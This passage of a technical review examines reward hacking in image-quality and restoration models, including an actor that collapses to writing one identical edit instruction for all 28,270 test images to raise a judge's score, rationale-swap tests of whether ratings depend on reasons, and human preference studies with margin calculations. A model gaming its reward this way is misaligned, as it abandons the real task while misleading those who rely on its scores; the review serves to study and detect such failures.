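which gives 0.22 here. A gain of 2 points would earn 0.86, and a gain of 0.2 only 0.02. A small, careful correction therefore earns almost nothing, while a drastic edit can earn nearly the maximum of 1.

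The actor writes six answers for each photograph, and GRPO compares them. As with the gain-only reward in OARS, the answer whose edited image scores highest gets the highest reward, even if the edit changes what the photograph shows.

### Separate rewards for the reasons and the rating

The actor's rating earns a second reward for agreeing with human ratings. A "credit mask" keeps the two rewards apart. Leaving out GRPO's clipping and the KL penalty, the update follows

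Σ_reasoning A_edit · ∇ log p(token) + Σ_rating A_rating · ∇ log p(token)

where the first sum covers the tokens of the reasoning and the second covers those of the rating. A_edit is the advantage calculated from the judge's scores, and A_rating is the advantage calculated from human ratings.

Suppose an answer has a useful solution with an advantage of 1.2 and a bad rating with an advantage of −1.2. If training added the two advantages and applied the sum to every token, they would cancel out and the actor would learn nothing from the answer. With the mask, training makes the solution more probable and the rating less probable.

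Editing and judging every answer slows training. An epoch, one pass through the training photographs, takes about 12 hours with the full system and about 2 hours when the actor trains on ratings alone.

### What the edits revealed about training on ratings

Li and colleagues compared four versions of the actor. The SRCC column averages six test sets of photographs, deliberately damaged photographs and AI-generated images.

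| Training | Average SRCC | Mean change in the judge's score | Edits that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | −0.136 | 40.7% |
| Ratings only | 0.815 | −0.260 | 30.7% |
| Both rewards, not separated | 0.812 | +1.442 | 99.997% |
| Both rewards, separated | 0.812 | +1.079 | 98.8% |

Training on ratings taught the actor to rate images much more accurately, but edits based on its reasoning lowered the score even more than edits based on the untrained model's reasoning. Accurate ratings therefore don't guarantee reasoning that an editor can use.

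The reasons themselves may not have got worse. The actor trained on ratings never practised writing instructions for an editor, so it may have found the right flaw and described the repair badly. Some of the loss may also come from the editor, which can damage a photograph even when the instruction is sensible.

Adding the edit reward changed accuracy only slightly. The version with separate rewards did slightly worse than the version trained on ratings alone on the photographs in KonIQ-10k (0.917 against 0.938), slightly better on the damaged photographs in CSIQ (0.785 against 0.764), and almost the same on the AI-generated images in AGIQA-3K (0.739 against 0.740).

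### One edit for every photograph

The version without separate rewards gained the most, but it ended up writing the same instruction about a home, with only trivial differences in wording, for all 28,270 test images, whatever they showed.

The actor gives the same instruction for every photograph, so the instruction can't contain information about any particular one. The gain of 1.442 points must therefore come from the editor turning this instruction into a kind of picture that the judge scores highly. The gain is the worse result because the actor has stopped doing its task, which was to work out what is wrong with each photograph. The reward can't reflect this failure because it measures only how highly the judge scores the edited image.

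Three of the team's validation examples illustrate how this works:

| Example | Before the edit | After the edit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 | 4.37 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 3.84 | 4.32 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 4.36 | 0.593 |

All three images end at almost the same score, so the gain depends on how low the original scored. Li and colleagues observe that poor photographs gain more from editing, and take this as evidence that the system works as intended. In these three examples, an actor that ignores the photograph produces the same pattern.

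With separate rewards, the actor wrote 23,457 distinct solutions for 28,044 images. That is far better than one, but any substantial change of wording counts as a new solution. The team's audit also found that more than 90% of this actor's solutions shared a template of super-resolution and smoothing from step 407 of training to the end at step 1,455. The solution for the bicycle follows this template. The actor seems to have learned to list the objects in the picture and ask for much the same treatment each time.

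Counting duplicates also detects a collapse late. Without separate rewards, the dwelling theme first appeared in more than 90% of solutions at step 265, but a single sentence didn't pass 90% until 286 steps later, at step 551.

Something other than the mask may have prevented the full collapse, since the two five-epoch runs also applied the KL penalty differently and the team ran each only once. Three one-epoch runs that started from the same trained model give a cleaner comparison. The table shows their gain on the same 5,843 images and the share of answers with distinct text.

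| Training | Change in score | Distinct evidence | Distinct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch, not separated | +0.837 | 0.01% | 50.6% |
| One epoch, separated | +0.917 | 1.2% | 94.5% |
| One epoch, separated, KL penalty | +0.788 | 24.0% | 75.2% |
| Five epochs, not separated, KL penalty | +1.431 | 74.7% | 0.004% |
| Five epochs, separated, KL penalty | +1.071 | 83.1% | 83.6% |

The first two rows differ only in the mask. Separation increased the gain and raised the number of distinct evidence texts from 3 to 291, which is still few for 23,599 images. Adding the KL penalty raised the number to 5,668 but lowered the gain. On a later model card, Li and colleagues recommend this third version over the five-epoch one.

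Checking only rating accuracy, or only whether one part of the answer varies, can miss these failures. In the five-epoch run without separation, the evidence and ratings still varied from image to image, but the solution stayed the same. The ratings also had a normal correlation with human ratings, although they were off by 1.05 points on average, compared with 0.54 for the separated version.

### Other editors and other judges

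An actor could learn to exploit a particular editor and judge. To test for this, Li and colleagues compared reasoning from MR-IQA-2, the untrained model and Q-Insight on 5,866 test images. MR-IQA-2 still had the largest gains when they replaced the editor with another model, Mage-Flow. Replacing the judge with Q-Insight or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not change the direction of the gains either. GPT-5.6 Sol chose MR-IQA-2's edit in 81.4% of three-way comparisons, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

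These tests are good evidence that the actor does not depend on the quirks of one editor or judge. They are weaker evidence that people would like the edits, because the judges may share a bias. Of the low-level features the team examined, a change in sharpness had the strongest and most consistent link with a higher score, and no-reference judges are known to give sharper images higher scores.

The team partly answers this concern by showing that, on unedited images from all six datasets, human ratings also tend to rise with sharpness and the judge's scores follow similar curves. But the judge has to compare an unedited image with the output of a generative editor. Judges that agree well with people on photographs often do much worse on generative outputs, as DISRQAD showed for super-resolution, so a judge could match people on every original and still overrate the edited versions.

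Larger edits also tended to produce larger gains. The correlation between the gain and the LPIPS distance from the original ranged from 0.37 to 0.56 across datasets. This may be because poor photographs need more repair, but the same correlation would appear if the judge gave higher scores to images in the editor's style.

Some edits replace part of the scene. In one of the paper's examples, the editor turned a night sky into a blue daytime sky and the judge's score rose. Night is not a flaw, so the higher score does not confirm any diagnosis. A judge that scores one image at a time has no basis for penalizing the change, since nothing is wrong with a blue sky, so switching to another such judge wouldn't help.

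Li and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the editor can make the results misleading, either by spoiling an image when the actor's instruction was right or by changing what the image shows. The audited runs had no explicit safeguard against changes to the content. Li and colleagues recommend having independent human or human-like raters measure separately whether the editor followed the instruction, kept the meaning and improved the quality. All the judges in the comparisons above are models.

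### A useful remedy with a wrong diagnosis

Even if people agreed on whether an edit improved the image, the result could still be misleading evidence about the rationale. In the invented photograph from the last section, a cyclist is blurred by motion under a slightly noisy sky. Suppose an answer wrongly attributes the poor quality to the noise, but its edit instruction is "sharp, natural detail throughout". The editor sharpens the cyclist and the score rises, so the wrong diagnosis is rewarded. If another answer correctly identifies the motion blur and includes an instruction to remove it, but the editor distorts the cyclist's face, the score falls and the correct diagnosis is penalized.

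Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They treat evidence and solution together as reasoning, and say that training may improve the solutions without improving the evidence. But they argue that a solution that improves the image through relevant changes indicates a better understanding of the image's flaws.

That argument depends largely on the word "relevant", but the score doesn't measure relevance. A request for sharper detail improves many photographs whose main problem is something else. In the five-epoch run without separation, about three quarters of the evidence texts were distinct, but all of them led to the same solution. A large gain is therefore possible even when the solution has no connection to the evidence. The separated version may connect them more closely, but the number of distinct solutions can't establish that, and the answer about the bicycle, which leaves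 the colour cast untreated, gives some reason to doubt it.

Some edits look specific to the image. For a photograph of a dog, the trained actor recommended cropping out a distracting foot near the border. This edit is hard to propose without noticing the foot, so it is reasonable evidence of a correct observation. Examples like this suggest that the test works best when the edit would suit few other photographs.

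One alternative is to reward the accuracy of the text directly. *ReasonEdit* (2026) does this for written critiques of edited images, using a learned reward model that has access to the original image, the edited image and the instruction. The reward is

0.3 · logicality + 0.4 · accuracy + 0.3 · usefulness

Suppose a false but useful critique scores 0.9 for logicality, 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for usefulness, which gives it a reward of 0.58. A true but less useful critique, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, gets 0.78. MR-IQA-2's reward has no separate term for accuracy, so it would be higher for the more useful critique, even though that one is false. The drawback of a separate accuracy score is that it comes from another learned model, which the model writing the critiques can learn to exploit.

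An edit could test the evidence more directly if the editor received only that evidence, with an instruction to remove the flaw it describes and change nothing else. If the editor followed the instruction and people preferred the edited image to the original, their preference would support the diagnosis.

### How much the editor changes by itself

A fair test needs a control that shows what the editor does without a rationale to follow. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes such a control in a related experiment. An editor removes one object from a photograph, such as a backpack, and the researchers measure how far a model's answer probabilities shift and check whether its explanation mentions the object. This tests whether the explanation reflects what influences the model, rather than what lowers people's ratings, but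 both kinds of test have to account for the editor's own effects on the image.

For 500 photographs, the researchers also told the editor to preserve the content. The shift runs from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (completely different).

| When the model explains itself | Shift with content preserved | Shift with object removed |
|---|---|---|
| After answering | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Before answering | 0.079 | 0.138 |

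Removing the object clearly had an effect of its own, but a control edit meant to change nothing produced 36% of the shift in the first case and 57% in the second. Without that control, one would have credited the whole shift to the missing object. Three annotators also checked the edits, and in 93% of their 180 judgements the right object had been removed.

MR-IQA-2's ablation has no comparable control. Useful controls would be asking the editor to leave the photograph unchanged, giving it the same generic request for every photograph, and giving it a solution written for a different photograph. The collapsed actor happens to provide the second, because it gives the same instruction every time. On the common set of images, that instruction gained 0.36 points more than the solutions the other actor wrote for each photograph. It is not a neutral baseline, since training had selected it for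 high scores, but the result means that a gain of 1.07 points need not come from knowing what is wrong with the image.

The third control would measure the part of the gain that depends on the photograph:

gain with its own solution − gain with another photograph's solution

If the actor's own solutions gained 1.07 points and borrowed ones gained 0.95, only 0.12 points of the gain would depend on matching the solution to the photograph. A small difference would not be surprising, because so many of the solutions are built on the same template.

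### Whether the rating depends on the reasons

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of swap to test ratings in *Of Chains and Gains*. (This is not the Li team behind MR-IQA-2.) They showed a judge an image, gave it the rationale it had written for a different image, and let it finish with a score. The judges were versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 or 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B), before and after reinforcement learning on the ratings in KADID-10k. The training rewarded either accurate scores, as in Q-Insight, or correct rankings, as in VisualQuality-R1. The table gives SRCC values on the KADID-10k test images.

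| Judge | Own rationale | Swapped rationale, ratings of the image in view | Swapped rationale, ratings of the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 7B | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| Untrained, 32B | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| Score reward, 7B | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| Score reward, 32B | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |
| Ranking reward, 7B | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 |

The untrained judges relied on the rationale, so swapping it made them score the wrong image. After training, the 7B judges relied mostly on the image they were shown, and swapping the rationale hardly changed the scores of the one trained on rankings. The trained 32B judge still depended heavily on the rationale.

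Although a wrong rationale can mislead these judges, replacing the rationale with meaningless filler of the same length barely lowered accuracy for any of them, including the untrained ones.

The trained judges' rationales contain useful information. Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained 7B judge the rationales written by the version trained on scores, and the untrained judge's SRCC rose from 0.601 to 0.876. Training had improved the rationales but made the 7B judge's own score depend on them less.

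MR-IQA-2 is a similar size, but its ablation does not include this test. Li and colleagues say that the mask preserves the causal relation from reasoning to rating, and the rating does come after the reasoning in each answer. But the mask also keeps the rating reward from reaching the reasoning, so the actor gets no reward for writing reasons that help it rate the image. It could learn to write good instructions for the editor while rating the photograph from the pixels alone. We would then expect to see an occasional rating of 4.3 beside a complaint of significant noise and colour cast, and a user who fixed the noise and colour could not assume that those flaws had determined the rating.

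## Human tests of systems trained or steered by a judge

Most of the evidence so far comes from using one judge to score models trained on another, and the two judges may make the same mistakes. Having people compare the trained model's images with those of another system avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on the choice of that system.

### What Adv-GRPO's two win rates measure

Mao and colleagues report in their abstract that people preferred Adv-GRPO's images 70.0% of the time for image quality and 72.4% for aesthetics. These figures come from two different models with two different opponents. The 70.0% belongs to the version trained on PickScore, and the opponent was Flow-GRPO trained on the same reward. The 72.4% belongs to the version trained with the DINOv2 classifier, and the opponent was Stable Diffusion 3 without any reinforcement learning. (The paper's introduction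 calls the 70.0% an aesthetics result, but the abstract and the results section both call it image quality.)

For each prompt, the raters chose the better of two images on aesthetics (visual appeal and composition), quality (coherent structure without artifacts), and alignment with the prompt.

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO both started from Stable Diffusion 3. Raters preferred the Adv-GRPO model trained on PickScore to Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but they preferred Stable Diffusion 3 on image quality. Adv-GRPO's 70.0% win rate over Flow-GRPO on quality therefore shows only that it lost less quality than Flow-GRPO did. Training raised Flow-GRPO's PickScore, yet people rated its image quality below Stable Diffusion 3's. This is direct human evidence of reward hacking, at least for quality. The raters did not say which image they preferred overall, so the better aesthetics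 might still outweigh the loss.

The version trained with the DINOv2 classifier beat the untrained generator on all three criteria. It also beat a Flow-GRPO model whose reward was similarity in DINOv2 features, with win rates of 66.3% on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. Because both rewards use the same features, this comparison is a fairer test of the adversarial classifier than the one against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, where the win rate on quality was 93.5%.

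The paper gives two accounts of the number of votes behind these figures. The main text describes 12 experts, 100 prompts per setting and ten comparisons, for 12,000 judgements in total. The appendix describes three experts per question and 300 data points. The reported percentages fit the main text better. With 300 votes, every share would be a multiple of a third of a percent, which rules out 72.4% and 93.5% unless the team dropped some votes. Both are possible with 1,200 votes per comparison. The votes are not independent opinions, because the experts agreed on scoring criteria beforehand and the team resolved inconsistent answers.

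### Studies of restored images

Liu and colleagues asked about realism and fidelity separately. They compared DiT4SR trained on FinPercep-RM with four other models, and these are the shares of choices that went to their model:

| Compared with | Realism | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DiT4SR before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| SeeSR | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| DiffBIR | 84.2% | 80.1% |
| DreamClear | 76.4% | 74.2% |

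The first row is the most useful because it shows what the extra training did to one model. The fidelity answers are harder to interpret. They differ clearly from the realism answers only for SeeSR, so some raters may have called an image faithful because it looked good. The paper doesn't report whether raters saw the low-resolution input or the original, and without either they could only guess at fidelity. It also doesn't report the number of raters or images.

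The human test did not include the version of DiT4SR trained on CLIP-IQA, so it is unknown how people would have compared the images produced with the two rewards. The evidence that CLIP-IQA damaged the images comes from LPIPS, other judges and example images.

To test OARS, Zhao and colleagues showed 27 expert researchers the results of several methods on 12 low-resolution photographs and asked them to choose their favourite for each. OARS received 47.62% of the votes, and DP²O-SR, another super-resolution model trained by preference optimisation, came second with 27.68%. These shares match 160 and 93 votes out of 336, which would take 28 raters, so the reported number of raters may be off by one. OARS received 63% of the votes cast for these two models. A direct comparison might give a different figure, because raters who chose a third method did not say which of the two they preferred.

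OARS was designed to balance appearance against fidelity, but the raters gave a single overall preference. The main paper reports no human comparison between models trained with the full COMPASS reward and with the gain-only reward. The gain-only model produced severe artifacts but scored higher on several judges, so the comparison would show whether people notice artifacts that those scores did not reflect.

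Xu and colleagues report no human study of their difficulty-adaptive training and measure the results with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID.

MagnifiQ is included for contrast, since no judge trains or steers it. It enlarges a photograph in stages, guided by text descriptions of small regions. Reddy and colleagues had five people compare it with FaithDiff on 50 pairs of restored images, without knowing which system made each image. MagnifiQ won 161 of the 250 votes and FaithDiff 50, with 39 for no preference. Yet FaithDiff's images were closer to the originals on LPIPS (0.407 against 0.504) and DISTS (0.212 against 0.222). Full-reference judges and human preference can therefore disagree even when neither has been used for training.

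The next table sets the studies side by side.

| System | Images and raters | Question | Compared with | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-GRPO, PickScore reward | 100 prompts, 12 raters | Image quality | Flow-GRPO with the same reward | 70.0% | Overall preference, variety |
| Adv-GRPO, DINOv2 reward | 100 prompts, 12 raters | Aesthetics | Untrained Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.4% | Overall preference, variety |
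| FinPercep-RM | Not stated | Realism and fidelity | DiT4SR before reinforcement learning | 78.9% and 76.8% | Training on CLIP-IQA |
| OARS | 12 photographs, 27 raters | Favourite result | Several methods, DP²O-SR second | 47.6% against 27.7% | Fidelity by itself, the gain-only reward |
| Difficulty-adaptive training | None | None | None | None | Any human preference |
| MagnifiQ (no judge) | 50 pairs, 5 raters | Preferred image | FaithDiff | 64.4% against 20.0% | The effect of a judge |

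People have tested trained systems on both AI-generated and restored images, but the restoration studies in the table cover only super-resolution. None uses a current no-reference judge as the reward for low-light correction, deraining or deblurring. Ding and colleagues' 2020 experiment did include denoising and deblurring, but it used older networks and full-reference judges.

There is less evidence on ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study used human comparisons to rank judges as targets for enhancement, so the comparisons don't show how often enhancement improves a typical photograph. None of these studies tests a restoration agent that chooses between tools by score, such as Q-Agent or 4KAgent.

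### What a small study can establish

If people have no real preference between two systems, each should get about half the votes. With n independent votes, the result will fall within

1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5 / n)

of 50% about 95% of the time. For the 250 votes on MagnifiQ and FaithDiff, this margin is 6 points.

But five votes on the same pair are not independent. If FaithDiff happens to distort a face in one pair, all five people will probably vote against it. In the extreme case where everyone always agrees, the study has only 50 independent results and the margin is 14 points. Real studies lie somewhere between. With k pairs, m raters per pair and a correlation ρ between two people's votes on the same pair, the margin is

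1.96 · √(0.25 · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (k · m))

None of the studies reports ρ, so the middle column below uses an assumed value of 0.3. The table treats the OARS study as a two-way comparison of the same size.

| Study | Independent votes (ρ = 0) | Some agreement (ρ = 0.3) | Full agreement (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-GRPO, 100 prompts and 12 raters | 3 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| MagnifiQ, 50 pairs and 5 raters | 6 points | 9 points | 14 points |
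| OARS, 12 photographs and 27 raters | 5 points | 16 points | 28 points |

Adv-GRPO's 70.0% is outside even the widest margin, and so is MagnifiQ's result, however undecided votes are counted. MagnifiQ has 64.4% of all votes, 72.2% if each undecided vote is split evenly between the two systems, and 76.3% if undecided votes are left out. Five raters can therefore be enough to establish a large preference, at least among these raters and for this kind of image.

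OARS's lead over DP²O-SR is less secure. It received 63% of the votes for the two models, 13 points above an even split but within the 16-point margin. More raters would hardly help, since even a thousand people rating the same 12 photographs would leave a margin of 15.5 points. Spreading about the same number of votes over 48 photographs, with seven people for each, would reduce the margin to 9 points.

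FinPercep-RM's results can't go in the table because the number of images is unknown. Its 78.9% preference rate over the original DiT4SR for realism is far enough from 50% that a dozen independent images would rule out chance.

Small samples are most likely to miss rare flaws. If none of 50 restored photographs contains an altered face, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. With 12 photographs, it could be as high as 22%. A preference study is also weak evidence of what people unlike its raters would prefer. Mao et al. and Zhao et al. both used experts, who may notice artifacts that ordinary viewers miss or be more bothered by them.

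### The case for putting human judgement first

Human studies are uncommon in restoration research. The position paper *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) lists 26 papers on restoration methods published between 2014 and 2025. Twenty-five of them reported PSNR, and only five included a user study.

Yu and colleagues argue that this habit steers researchers towards raising scores because reviewers expect better numbers, even where the scores no longer match what people see. They show that applying a simple sharpening filter or changing the method used to shrink the test image can raise no-reference scores. Some judges also score a restored image above the original when the restoration sharpens a background that the photographer deliberately left out of focus.

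They suggest that judges have fallen behind the models they assess. Judges are usually trained on between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand images, while the restoration model SUPIR was trained on 20 million. This difference in training data may explain part of the problem, but not why no-reference judges miss invented detail.

Their strongest example shows why even a human study needs more than one overall figure. People rated SUPIR, a diffusion model, at least as good as the older network HAT in 83.5% of comparisons. But they rated HAT at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7% of comparisons on hand-drawn images and 66.6% on cartoons and comics. The overall result therefore depends on how many drawings the test includes. If drawings make up a tenth of the images people want restored, a random sample of 12 has a 28% chance of containing none. Yu and colleagues don't state how many people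 or images their study used, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Yu and colleagues consider automatic measures necessary for training and quick comparisons. They also accept that medical imaging and remote sensing need physical accuracy more than visual appeal. But they object to treating automatic scores as the main evidence of progress when an image is meant to please a viewer.

Human studies are slow, expensive and hard to standardise. Preferences vary between individuals and cultures, and the same person may choose differently on another day, whereas a published judge gives the same image the same score every time.

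Asking people to rate images at every training step would be expensive, but cost is a weak reason to leave them out of the final test. Three thousand comparisons at 15 seconds each take 12.5 hours of rating, which costs little compared with training a large image model. A more serious problem is that the results may not be repeatable. Publishing the images and individual votes would let other researchers check the analysis and rerun the test, but new raters might still disagree with the first group.

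The result of a human test also depends on the question raters are asked. They rate Adv-GRPO trained on PickScore above Stable Diffusion 3 for aesthetics but below it for quality. The same can happen in restoration, where an invented but attractive window may improve an image's rating for appearance and lower its rating for fidelity. This is a reason to ask several questions and report the answer to each. It applies just as much to judges, since their training data came from people who answered one particular question.

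Yu and colleagues propose a public site where people compare anonymous pairs of images and each system receives an Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 64%

Such a site would collect far more votes than a single research team can. It would need separate ratings for each type of scene, as the paper recommends for benchmarks, because one rating per system would hide the reversal between SUPIR and HAT. The paper also suggests using the votes to train new automatic judges. They might be more accurate, but a generator could learn to exploit them too, and people would still have to check the results.

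### Ratings at several points in training

All the studies in the table compare finished systems, so they can show whether one model ended up better than another, but not when training stopped helping. Because reward hacking develops during training, a direct test for it has to track both the judge's score and people's ratings throughout.

Such a test would go as follows:

1. Before training, set aside prompts or damaged photographs that neither the generator nor the judge will train on.
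2. Save copies of the generator at several points in training, including the start.
3. Make an image from every saved copy for each of these inputs, and score it with the judge.
4. Show raters each image beside the one from the starting model, in random order and without labels.
5. Plot the share of people who prefer the trained model against the judge's average score.

Raters need to see the input, which is the prompt for a generated image and the damaged photograph for a restored one. They should first choose the image that looks better and then, separately, the one that is more faithful. For the second question they should also see the original where one exists, because an invented digit can fit the damaged photograph perfectly. Showing the original only at that stage keeps it from influencing their answer about appearance.

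The invented results below, for a super-resolution model, show what such a test could reveal.

| Training step | Judge's score | Looks better than the starting model | More faithful than the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 0.58 | 62% | 51% |
| 400 | 0.64 | 68% | 49% |
| 800 | 0.70 | 66% | 41% |
| 1,600 | 0.76 | 47% | 30% |

The judge's score rises throughout training. Researchers who tested the model at step 800 and asked only about appearance would find a 66% win rate and conclude that the training had worked, although fidelity had already fallen. Researchers who tested it at step 1,600 would find no benefit and might blame the judge, even though stopping at step 400 would have given better-looking images with about the same fidelity.

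With 200 photographs, three raters for each and the same assumed correlation of 0.3, each percentage has a margin of about 5 points. The fall from 68% to 47% would be clear, but the difference between 68% and 66% would be too small to distinguish from chance. To confirm that quality had fallen, raters could compare images from the best and final copies directly. The researchers should use new photographs for this comparison, because the lead of the copy with the highest win rate is probably partly due to chance.

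The spacing of the copies also matters, because the point at which training collapses varies. Training on HPS collapsed much earlier in the Pref-GRPO experiments than with Janus-Pro. Researchers could save copies often, have people rate a few, and then have them rate more from the interval where the ratings start to fall. They should also show raters groups of images from different prompts, because a generator that makes every picture in the same style can still win most comparisons of single images.

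Plotting preference against the score also allows a fair comparison between training methods that learn at different speeds. In Mao and colleagues' study, for example, Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO reached almost the same PickScore, but people preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality, so Adv-GRPO lost less quality in reaching that score.

The main experiments in these papers do not include human ratings of images from several points in training. Mao and colleagues come closest by comparing the untrained generator with the finished models. They found that PickScore rose while image quality fell, but a model from halfway through training might have been better than both.

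Xu and colleagues may have collected some of the missing data for restored images. They retrained their judge on outputs that people had helped label, but the paper does not report the labels. Comparing those labels with the judge's scores for the same images before retraining could show whether the judge had begun to overrate the model's output.
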